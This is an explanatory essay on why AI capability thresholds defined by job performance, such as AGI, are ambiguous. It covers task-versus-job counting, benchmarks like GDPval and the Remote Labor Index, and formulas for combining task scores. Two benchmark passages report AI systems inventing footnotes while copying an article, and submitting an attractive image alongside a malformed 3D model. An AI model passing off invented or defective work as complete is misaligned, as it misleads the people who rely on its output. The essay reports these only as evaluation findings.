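# Why it is hard to tell whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold defined by job performance

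## Thresholds that compare AI with people at work

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that an AI system either has or has not reached. Reaching it usually has a consequence, such as a payment falling due, a forecast coming true or a company taking a precaution. Many of the best-known thresholds compare AI systems with people at paid work. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several AI companies name as their goal. One common definition of AGI is a system that beats people at most paid work. Job-based thresholds are attractive because everyone has some idea of what a job is, and employers already judge whether people can do one. They are hard to apply because a job consists of different tasks, and AI systems are uneven across tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), describes current systems as "very jagged", better than any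 person at some things and worse than almost everyone at others.

A hypothetical paralegal works 40 hours a week on 20 tasks of two hours each. A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as drafting a contract clause. An AI system does 19 of the tasks far better than the paralegal but cannot finish the twentieth, getting a signed statement from a witness. Does the system outperform the paralegal at the job?

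Yes and no are both fair answers. The system is well ahead for 38 of the 40 hours, so it wins on almost any average of the 20 results. But a law firm that let the paralegal go would need someone else to get witness statements, so if doing the job means delivering everything the job delivers, the system does not do it. A decathlete who records no mark in one event can still win on points, while a triathlete who drops out of the run has no placing. An assessor who has only the words "outperforms humans at the job" cannot tell which of these ways of scoring applies.

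### Nilsson's employment test and the OpenAI Charter

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. He defined progress towards that point as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (quoted from the long extract in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). His sample of 22 jobs, taken from an American list of job classifications, includes financial examiner, computer programmer and paralegal, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008) said in a set of lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive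 Science*, that the full list had more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too hard, and replied that people do all of these jobs, so a machine at the human level would have to do them too.

Nilsson's measure requires only that a machine do a job "acceptably", which is a lower bar than outperforming anyone, so a machine that did the paralegal's job no better than a mediocre employee would count. But the measure counts whole "jobs", and a firm without its witness statements would probably not call the paralegal's job acceptably done, so this job would add nothing to the fraction. Nilsson also used tasks as a unit. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage from the same Nilsson article, which says human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay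 could be automated".

Counting tasks and counting jobs can give very different results. Suppose every job in the economy were like the paralegal's, with 19 tasks that the system can do and one that it cannot. An assessor who counts tasks would report 95 percent, and one who counts jobs would report zero. A second system that can do every task in 60 percent of jobs and nothing in the rest would score 60 percent either way. The choice of unit therefore determines which system ranks higher. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal for their research roadmap as a pragmatic choice, because they considered human intelligence too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure to be practical. This ambiguity does little harm in a goal for a research field, but it does more when money or a safety plan depends on whether a system has reached the threshold.

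The wording that most people now quote is from 2018. In its Charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of this definition leaves the assessor something to settle:

- "Highly autonomous" implies that the system needs little help, with no indication of how little.
- "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", but it could refer to quality, speed or cost, and "humans" could be typical workers or the best ones.
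- "Most" could mean just over half or nearly all.
- "Economically valuable" suggests that some work should weigh more than other work, and so calls for a set of prices.
- "Work" could be tasks or jobs.

Todd takes the definition to mean that one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and he judged in 2026 that AI had clearly not met it. This reading is sensible and probably what many people have in mind, but it changes "most" to "almost any" and "work" to "job". On a more literal reading, a system might meet the definition if it outperforms people for 51 percent of working time, weighted by value. In the imagined economy of paralegals, the system easily passes on the literal reading, but on Todd's it passes only if a firm would choose the system over a person and do without the twentieth task.

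*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of such definitions, includes two more tightly worded ones from surveys of AI experts. In 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which specifies whom to compare the machines with but leaves the paralegal's case open. Katja Grace and colleagues, in a survey first run in 2016, set the threshold at the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 19-of-20 system clearly fails this definition because of the words "unaided" and "every". But a single task anywhere in the economy can then delay the threshold for years, during which machines might be doing nearly everything else.

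Definitions based on cognitive abilities avoid jobs altogether and score a system on faculties such as memory, reasoning and visual processing. Todd describes one from 2025 that covers ten faculties, on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent against a human level of 100. These definitions do not solve the problem for people whose question is about work. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply doing what people did before, so a comparison with human abilities may be no guide to how useful a system will be. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes the opposite objection, that skill at particular tasks is a poor proxy for intelligence. He may be right, but his objection matters less for a contract or safety commitment that depends on what machines can do in the economy, since such agreements do not need a measure of intelligence.

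### Jobs, occupations, and what employers have adopted

A job is the set of tasks that one employed person is responsible for, and it includes the work of fitting them together, such as noticing that a witness's account contradicts the draft contract and changing the draft. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as paralegal. Two paralegals in different firms share an occupation but may have different lists of tasks. Statistics usually describe occupations, AI evaluations usually test tasks, and the thresholds usually mention jobs or just "work", so an assessor has to translate between these levels and loses information in the process.

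Labeling a whole occupation as automatable or not hides how many of its tasks a machine can do. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, treated occupations as bundles of tasks, with routine occupations consisting mainly of tasks that follow well-defined procedures. Yet its initial labels applied to whole occupations. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, machine-learning researchers gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks and a 0 if not, and the study used these labels to estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. If a machine could do 19 of a paralegal's 20 tasks, the researchers would still have to choose 1 or 0, and a reader of the 47 percent figure could not tell which they had chosen.

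Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Tom Mitchell rated occupations by their suitability for machine learning. In MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, Brynjolfsson presents the ratings as a guide to which occupations firms could reorganise rather than eliminate, because in most of them people and machines contribute different skills. The research concerned the machine learning of the late 2010s, and AI can now do a considerably larger share of tasks. It still suggests that partly automated jobs like the paralegal's are typical.

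What a system can do when properly set up (capability) also differs from what employers have handed over to it (adoption). Nilsson wanted his test to measure capability. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that favours his test over three others, quotes his refinement that the test should be whether we could automate the jobs, whether or not anybody has done so. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise treats the effect on wages and employment as a separate and contested matter, which depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

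Payroll data cannot show whether a system has reached a capability threshold. A firm may keep its paralegal for years beside a system that could do all 20 tasks, because of the law, the cost of switching, or habit. It may also dismiss the paralegal too early and pass the witness statements to an overworked solicitor, so that the job disappears from the statistics while a person still does part of it. Some definitions also depend on prices by design, including Grace and colleagues' "more cheaply" and Todd's "prefer to hire". A system could meet either one because computing became cheaper, with no change in what it can do.

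### What depends on the verdict

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is the clearest case of money depending on such a threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces its published wording. From 2019 Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies, which were to lapse once AGI arrived. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue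 through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and the inference looks sound, though neither company has said so as directly.

The contract was never public, and the $100 billion figure comes from a news report about investor documents. The two companies had excellent lawyers and a great deal at stake, and they apparently did not rely on the comparison with human workers alone. They turned to a financial threshold, then added a panel to judge whether the capability had been reached, and finally changed the terms so that the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

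Investors may still use such triggers. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* carries a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI would depend on an AGI milestone or an IPO. Reuters could not verify the report. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, the filings describe a milestone that would oblige Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days. The definition of the milestone is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relates to AGI.

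A safety commitment hangs on the same words. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Suppose a rival had the 19-of-20 system for every job in the economy. On a count of tasks the rival would already have succeeded. On a count of jobs, success would wait for the last task in most jobs, and nobody might be able to say whether that was two years off or ten. OpenAI's managers could conclude in good faith that the promise had fallen due, or that it had not. More recently Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission in terms of AGI and offered no definition of it. (Thresholds for automating AI research raise the same difficulty for one particular kind of job.)

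The ambiguity also affects forecasts. Two experts with identical views about the future may name years that are decades apart if one predicts when machines will match a typical person in most professions and the other predicts when they will beat human workers at every task. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes that governments have begun to refer to AGI in official strategies and policies, and that differing definitions could also change how those policies apply.

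### Five choices an assessor has to make

To judge whether a system has reached a job-based threshold, an evaluator must make five choices, whether or not the definition gives guidance on them. Each choice can reverse the conclusion in the paralegal example.

1. Which tasks to count. Nilsson's list includes dishwashing, while METR's working definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. If getting a witness statement requires a visit in person, an assessor who follows METR might strike that task from the list, and the system would then do 19 out of 19.

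2. What counts as passing. The standard might be an acceptable result, a typical worker's or an expert's, and somebody has to devise the test. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, on the model of the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Mitchell doubts that exams written for people transfer: a machine with a given score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do.

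3. How to combine the scores. A combining rule is the formula that turns 20 separate results into one result for the job. A simple average gives the system a high mark. A rule that takes the lowest of the 20 gives it a fail.

4. How to count human help. Somebody still spends two hours a week on the twentieth task, and somebody may also have to brief the system and check the other 19 outputs. Whether the system is "highly autonomous" depends on how much of this the assessor is willing to overlook.

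5. Which date's economic values to use. If pay follows hours, the witness statement is worth a twentieth of the job today. Once machines do the other 19 tasks for next to nothing, it may be worth most of what the job still earns, and people disagree about which of the two values belongs in the threshold.

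## Listing a job's tasks and testing each one

The paralegal example included a list of 20 tasks. For a real job, an assessor has to find or compile that list, and asking every employee in an economy what they do is impractical. Two large studies of AI at work started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that defines occupations and lists the tasks people do in each.

### What O*NET lists and what it leaves out

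*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, used an edition of O*NET with 18,786 tasks. Each task is a short statement of something people in the occupation do. An entry for paralegals might read "draft contract clauses". O*NET also includes ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency, and an assessor can use these ratings as weights.

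*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used the ratings to select occupations done mostly on a computer. It had a language model label each task as digital or not, and classed an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its weighted total. Non-digital tasks can therefore make up to 40 percent of a "digital" occupation, and the test leaves them out.

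An O*NET list describes an occupation, so it will not exactly match the job of any one firm's paralegal. A list of this kind also has no natural place for some of the work that employers pay for:

- Coordination belongs to no single entry, because it consists of fitting the other tasks together.
- Exceptions disappear, because a task statement describes the usual case. The witness who has moved abroad, or who will only talk with a lawyer present, is not on the list.
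- Tacit knowledge is what experienced people know without ever having written it down, such as which clients expect a phone call before a letter.
- Responsibility for the result, such as answering for a missed court deadline, is not a task with an output at all.

An assessor could add entries for some of this, such as "coordinate with colleagues", but would then have to turn them into tests, and test designers tend to drop whatever is hard to standardise. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Mertens and colleagues required every test item to contain all the information needed to complete it. Even if a system passed every item on such a test, the assessor could learn almost nothing about how it handles the rest of the job.

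Researchers can also start from sources other than O*NET. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found O*NET's categories a poor fit for freelance work and used those of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers.

### Splitting and merging tasks

A job has no natural division into tasks, so an AI system's score depends on how the assessor divides the work. Suppose five assessors watch the same paralegal for the same 40-hour week and test the same AI system, which can do everything except get a signed witness statement. If they divide the work differently, their scores could range from 0 to 97 percent.

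| How the assessor divides the job | Tasks | Passed | Share by count | Share by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 20 | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| Each of the 19 tasks the system can do, split in two | 39 | 38 | 97.4% | 95% |
| The witness statement, split into four half-hour tasks, of which the system can do two | 23 | 21 | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| All the tasks, merged in groups of four | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
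| Whole client cases, two a week, each needing a witness statement | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The second assessor raises the score by splitting work the system has finished into smaller pieces, which is easy to do without noticing. The third looks more closely at the witness statement and finds that the system can locate the witness and write the questions, but cannot hold the interview or get the signature. The system therefore does more of the job than anyone thought, but its share by count goes down because one failure has become two.

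Weighting tasks by hours corrects both of these oddities, but it does not help when tasks are merged into larger units, because failing one task then means failing the whole unit. An assessor who counts whole client cases reports that the system completes none of them, and this may be the figure that matters most to a client.

Plain counts, which weight every task equally, are especially risky with O*NET because its tasks vary so much in size. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers estimated that the median test item would take 2.75 hours, but that a tenth of the items would take half an hour or less and another tenth would take 25 hours or more.

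There is probably no correct size for a task. The definition used here requires each task to have its own output, which rules out some unreasonable ways of dividing a job, but people can still disagree about whether a list of questions for a witness is an output if nobody asks them. An assessor can at least settle the list of tasks before testing starts, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results, and publish the hours alongside the task count.

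### Pass marks

The assessor then needs a standard for each task. The standard could be acceptable, typical or expert performance, or whether the person who normally does the task would use the output. Mertens and colleagues applied several of these standards to the same answers, which gives an unusually direct measure of how much the choice matters.

They first had GPT-4 screen the O*NET list and dropped every task on which a language model would save less than 10 percent of the worker's time. This left 11,768 tasks, or 63 percent of the list. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and they removed another 232 for which they could not get enough usable examples. The survey pool has a little over 11,500 tasks, and the results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 of them.

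Five models answered each example, out of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave the answers about 60,000 ratings, without knowing that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A rating of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, 7 means it is minimally sufficient without edits, 8 means it is comparable to an average worker's output, and 9 means it is better than that.

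Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. These scores match the definitions in the previous section fairly well. Nilsson's "acceptably" is roughly a 7, Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as a typical human" is an 8, and the OpenAI Charter's "outperform" is a 9. An assessor using the same ratings could therefore report that 60, 50 or 27 percent of the answers passed, depending on the definition.

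At the lowest mark, Mertens and colleagues say that models can do a minimally sufficient job on "roughly half to three-quarters" of the text-based tasks. That range excludes the tasks removed by the screening. If language models fail all of those, a pass rate of 60 percent on the remaining tasks comes to about 38 percent of the O*NET list. Even this rough figure is too high, because some of the remaining tasks are only partly text, and the examples tested only that part.

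The screening also produces some odd rankings. Of 22 occupational groups, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest pass rate, at 69 percent, and legal work had the lowest, at just under 50 percent. The study tested only a lift mechanic's written work, not lift repair, so the ranking doesn't show that a lift mechanic is easier to replace than a paralegal.

The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret because it is a share of answers. It could mean that models always succeed at six tasks in ten, or that they succeed at every task six times in ten. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer. Because different models answered each example, the ratings do not show how often one model would succeed at the same task on repeated tries.

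The study's title refers to two ways AI could progress. In a crashing wave, systems go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates rise gradually on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. When a task took a person ten times as long, the chance of an acceptable answer was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

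If they are right, the paralegal example is too tidy, because AI systems will not go from failing to passing real tasks one at a time. An assessor then has to set a required success rate as well as a pass mark, and the result depends heavily on that rate. By the second quarter of 2024, the best systems produced acceptable answers 60 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. For a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task length never exceeded about five minutes up to the third quarter of 2025.

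Newer systems are presumably better. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of the study's tasks at the minimally sufficient level, and 78 to 91 percent at the superior level. They describe these figures as an upper bound because the projections assume that progress continues at its recent pace.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

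GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both compare AI systems with experienced professionals on paid work. In early 2026, the best systems scored 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the RLI.

GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compare an AI system's output with a human expert's, without being told which is which. They pick the better one or call a tie, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because output from Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally included the model's name.

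The pass mark is therefore expert level, or more exactly the level of one particular expert's output as seen by another expert. Human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, so a fair amount of judgement goes into every score. In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

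The RLI consists of 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects took freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the average price was about $630. An AI system gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the complete deliverable. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and it passes if a majority thinks that it satisfies the brief at least as well and that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

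At the launch in October 2025 the best system passed 2.5 percent of projects. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The last of these is also the top score on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent.)

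The two tests seem to differ mainly in the work they include. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval at a very high reasoning setting and 2.5 percent on the RLI at a medium one, so the gap in scores is not due to testing different models. The pass marks don't explain much of the gap either, because both tests require output at least as good as a professional's.

GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in a text or an office document. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment in a spreadsheet. RLI projects have to be ones that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so the collection leans heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Brand and Burnham point out that AI systems are generally weaker at this sort of work than at text. The few RLI projects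 that systems passed at launch only partly fit this explanation. They included report writing and code for interactive charts, but also sound editing and logo design.

The RLI also tests larger bundles. A client who commissioned a 3D model and five animations will probably reject a delivery with three animations, however good they are. Mazeika and colleagues examined failed projects from the first round and found that 36 percent of deliverables were incomplete, 18 percent had corrupt or unusable files, and 15 percent were inconsistent between files, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to another. (Some had more than one of these problems, and 46 percent were of poor quality.) An assessor who scored each file separately would have given many of these projects partial credit. Merging the paralegal's tasks into client cases has the same effect.

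The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI do not fall as the human working time rises, and if anything go up slightly. This casts doubt on one of the reasons Brand and Burnham give for the low scores, that RLI projects take longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to do others that would take a person hours. The shallow slope that Mertens and colleagues found in text tasks also suggests that a long task is only a little harder for AI than a short one.

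GDPval tasks are also unusual in that the request contains the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when some of it was removed. RLI briefs are similarly complete, so this cannot explain the gap between the two scores, but it probably makes both higher than they would be in an office. APEX-Agents, a third test that Brand and Burnham review, places tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law among many irrelevant files. Its best score was 30 percent in February 2026, though the tasks take experts only about two hours. The comparison is imperfect because its developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

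The testing set-up may have caused some of the early RLI failures. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the later round, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent with an improved set-up, so better conditions alone did not raise scores much.

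Whether a project passes as work "a reasonable client would accept" also depends on who judges it and how closely they inspect it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

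Neither score measures the share of a job that AI can do. GDPval is better evidence about well-specified documents, and the RLI about complete multimedia commissions. Both omit work with other people, since GDPval leaves out communication between people and the RLI leaves out projects that need interaction with a client or work in a team. The paralegal's AI system could therefore score 100 percent on both and still be unable to get a witness to sign a statement. Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with high scores would lead people in these professions to do more delegating and checking, but would not replace whole jobs.

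### Three tasks from one person's job

Instead of using a large standard test, someone can try AI on their own work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes such a trial. An Epoch AI employee picked three tasks that staff had done, favouring difficult ones, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI systems to do it. The systems passed none of the three tasks, where passing meant producing a result the employee would use in practice.

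The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, a programming agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official model's, and some features were missing.

The second task was to write a newsletter article from supplied data, on a topic the employee had already covered. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a draft and revised it twice in response to about 40 comments. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that the employee would have preferred to start over. On the scale used by Mertens and colleagues, the article would probably score 3 or lower, although a less demanding editor might have given it a 5.

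The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes the employee about two hours of tedious work. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not do the copying and pasting. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes.

The trial tested models from early 2026, and several generations have appeared since. The employee expected progress, giving even odds of success by late 2027 for the website, around the end of 2028 for the article, and mid-2028 for the publishing. The results also rest on one person's judgment of three tasks, without blinding and with little effort to get the best out of the systems.

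Its advantage is that nobody had to simplify the tasks to make them testable. The publishing task would be hard to fit into GDPval because it produces no final document for an expert to compare. It consists of getting many small steps right across several websites, and an assessor working from a list of the employee's duties could easily have left it out as too trivial to test. The employee also thought that people often do not know what would hold an AI system back in a job until they run into it (see the section on changes in the job). If so, any list drawn up in advance will miss some of the tasks that matter.

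### Asking experts about tasks and about occupations

Forecasts, like tests, depend on whether the unit of work is a task or an occupation. In the AI Impacts surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation. In the 2023 edition, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted. It gave a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

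These answers seem to be the wrong way round. If a job is a set of tasks, including the work of fitting them together, a machine that can do every possible task can do every job. It can also do tasks that are not part of anyone's job. So full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks, and quite possibly earlier.

The answers would be consistent if respondents took "task" to mean the sort of thing that appears on a list, and "occupation" to mean the list plus coordination, exceptions and responsibility. They could then reasonably expect occupations to take longer to automate. But the phrase "every possible task" does not really fit this reading, since handling an exception is also something that a person does and a machine might do. If respondents did read it this way, they were answering a narrower question than the one they were asked.

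Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption when they read "occupation". It is easier to imagine a law that requires a human judge than one that requires a human to draft a paragraph. Such laws don't affect whether work can be automated, but people do not always separate that question from whether it will be. Or respondents may simply have thought of things AI already does when they read "tasks", and of surgeons and nurses when they read "occupations".

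The survey figures alone don't show which of these is right, but they suggest that the occupation forecast is not firm. In the 2022 edition, the 50 percent dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later, the task date had moved by 13 years and the occupation date by 48. The 10 percent dates are also much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

A gap of 69 years is hard to take literally, but its direction suggests that many AI researchers do not equate "all the tasks" with "the whole job", even when the wording strongly implies that they are the same.

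## Why 95 percent of the tasks is not 95 percent of the job

An assessor who has a list of tasks and a score for each one still needs a rule for combining the scores into one for the whole job, and the OpenAI Charter does not provide one. Most people would probably take an average, which is reasonable if extra quality on one task makes up for poor quality on another, but often it doesn't. For example, an excellent contract draft is little use to a client who loses the case because nobody got the witness to sign.

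### Four combining rules

A system might be 10 times as good as a person at tasks that carry 95 percent of a job's weight, and half as good at the tasks that carry the other 5 percent. Being 10 times as good could mean, for example, producing ten acceptable outputs in the time a person needs for one. A person scores 1 on every task, so a job score above 1 means the system outperforms the person. In the formulas, q₁ to qₙ are the system's scores on the n tasks, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the tasks, which add up to 1.

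The weighted sum is the ordinary average:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

In the example this is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 9.5. The weak tasks hardly affect the result.

The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

score = q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ × … × qₙ^wₙ

This gives 10^0.95 × 0.5^0.05, or about 8.6, which is close to the weighted sum. But a score of zero on any task would make the product zero.

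The weakest-task rule ignores the weights and takes the lowest score, which is 0.5:

score = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Economists have a more general formula for how inputs combine in production, and all three of these rules are special cases of it. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

score = (w₁q₁^r + w₂q₂^r + … + wₙqₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is very large, r is close to 1 and the formula becomes the weighted sum. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the weighted product, and as σ approaches 0, it becomes the weakest-task rule. Economists call tasks substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and the score in the example is 1 / (0.95/10 + 0.05/0.5), or about 5.1.

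| Combining rule | Elasticity | Score with the weak tasks at 0.5 | Score with the weak tasks at 0 | Highest possible score with the weak tasks at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | infinite | 9.5 | 9.5 | no limit |
| Weighted product | 1 | 8.6 | 0 | no limit |
| CES | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0 | 10 |
| CES | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Weakest task | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the system does the weak tasks at half human quality, it outperforms a person under every rule except the weakest-task rule. The verdict changes at an elasticity of about 0.19, so only an assessor who considers the tasks very strong complements would say the system falls short. If the system cannot do the weak tasks at all, as with the paralegal's system and the witness statement, the verdict changes at an elasticity of 1. Two assessors can then agree on every test result and still report scores of 9.5 and zero.

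### When strength can make up for weakness

The elasticity also determines whether great strength on most tasks can compensate for weakness on the rest:

- Above 1, enough strength compensates for any weakness, including complete failure.
- At 1, strength compensates for anything short of complete failure, and it takes surprisingly little. A system that is only 1 percent as good as a person on the weak 5 percent reaches human level overall if it is 27 percent better on everything else.
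- Below 1, the job score has a ceiling. However good the system becomes at its strong tasks, the job score cannot exceed the score on the weak tasks times (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)), where w is the weight of the weak tasks. For a weight of 5 percent, this multiplier is 20 at an elasticity of 0.5, about 2.7 at 0.25, and 1 at zero.

Because of this ceiling, the average of the task scores can mislead an assessor about progress. At an elasticity of 0.25, raising performance on the strong tasks from 10 times human level to 100 times leaves the job score at 1.4. Raising performance on the weak tasks from half of human level to human level nearly doubles the job score, to 2.7. The average would rise greatly in the first case and barely change in the second.

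A single elasticity is unlikely to suit every pair of tasks in a job. The paralegal's research memos for different clients add up, because a bad memo for one client does not spoil a good one for another. Within a single court filing, though, one bad part can spoil the rest. An assessor could apply the weakest-task rule within each client's case and then add up the cases. Counting whole client cases as tasks has the same effect, and in the paralegal example it gives zero. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economics paper that models income differences between countries, also combines rules, treating the inputs in a production chain as complements and the goods that consumers choose between as close substitutes.

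### The limit on speed

When speed is all that matters, an assessor can work out how much AI raises a worker's output without estimating an elasticity. Suppose AI does 19 of the paralegal's 20 tasks instantly, and the witness statement still takes two hours. The paralegal then finishes a week's work in two hours and can do 20 weeks' work in 40 hours. Output per worker rises 20-fold, and improving the AI on those 19 tasks cannot raise it further.

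The speedup is at most 1 divided by the share of working time that the remaining tasks originally took. If the witness statement takes 8 of the 40 hours, the limit is 5-fold, even though the AI does 19 of the 20 tasks. An assessor therefore can't work out the limit from the share of tasks the AI does without also knowing how long the tasks take.

A realistic speed-up falls well short of the limit. If AI does the 19 two-hour tasks 10 times as fast as a person, they take 3.8 hours instead of 38. Adding the two hours for the witness statement brings the week's work to 5.8 hours, so output rises about 7-fold. Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law. The CES formula gives the same result at an elasticity of 0.5. In the example above, a system that is 10 times as fast on 38 hours of work and half as fast on the other two needs 3.8 + 4 = 7.8 hours for the 40-hour week, which makes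 it 5.1 times as fast overall. An elasticity of 0.5 is therefore a natural choice when the scores are speeds and one worker does the tasks in turn.

The 20-fold figure assumes that the paralegal can move all 40 hours to witness statements. If witnesses were available for only two hours a week, the firm would complete no more cases than before. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the whole economy, includes the same effect. The faster workers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, the less those tasks limit output.

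To reach the 20-fold limit, the firm also needs 20 times as many cases, and nobody can spend time on the AI's work. If a person spent six minutes checking each of the other 19 outputs, the limit would fall to about 10-fold.

### How errors compound

Suppose all 20 of the paralegal's tasks have to go right for the week's work to be usable, and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82 percent. If the system gets each task right only 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 36 percent. For the whole job to succeed 95 percent of the time, each task has to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

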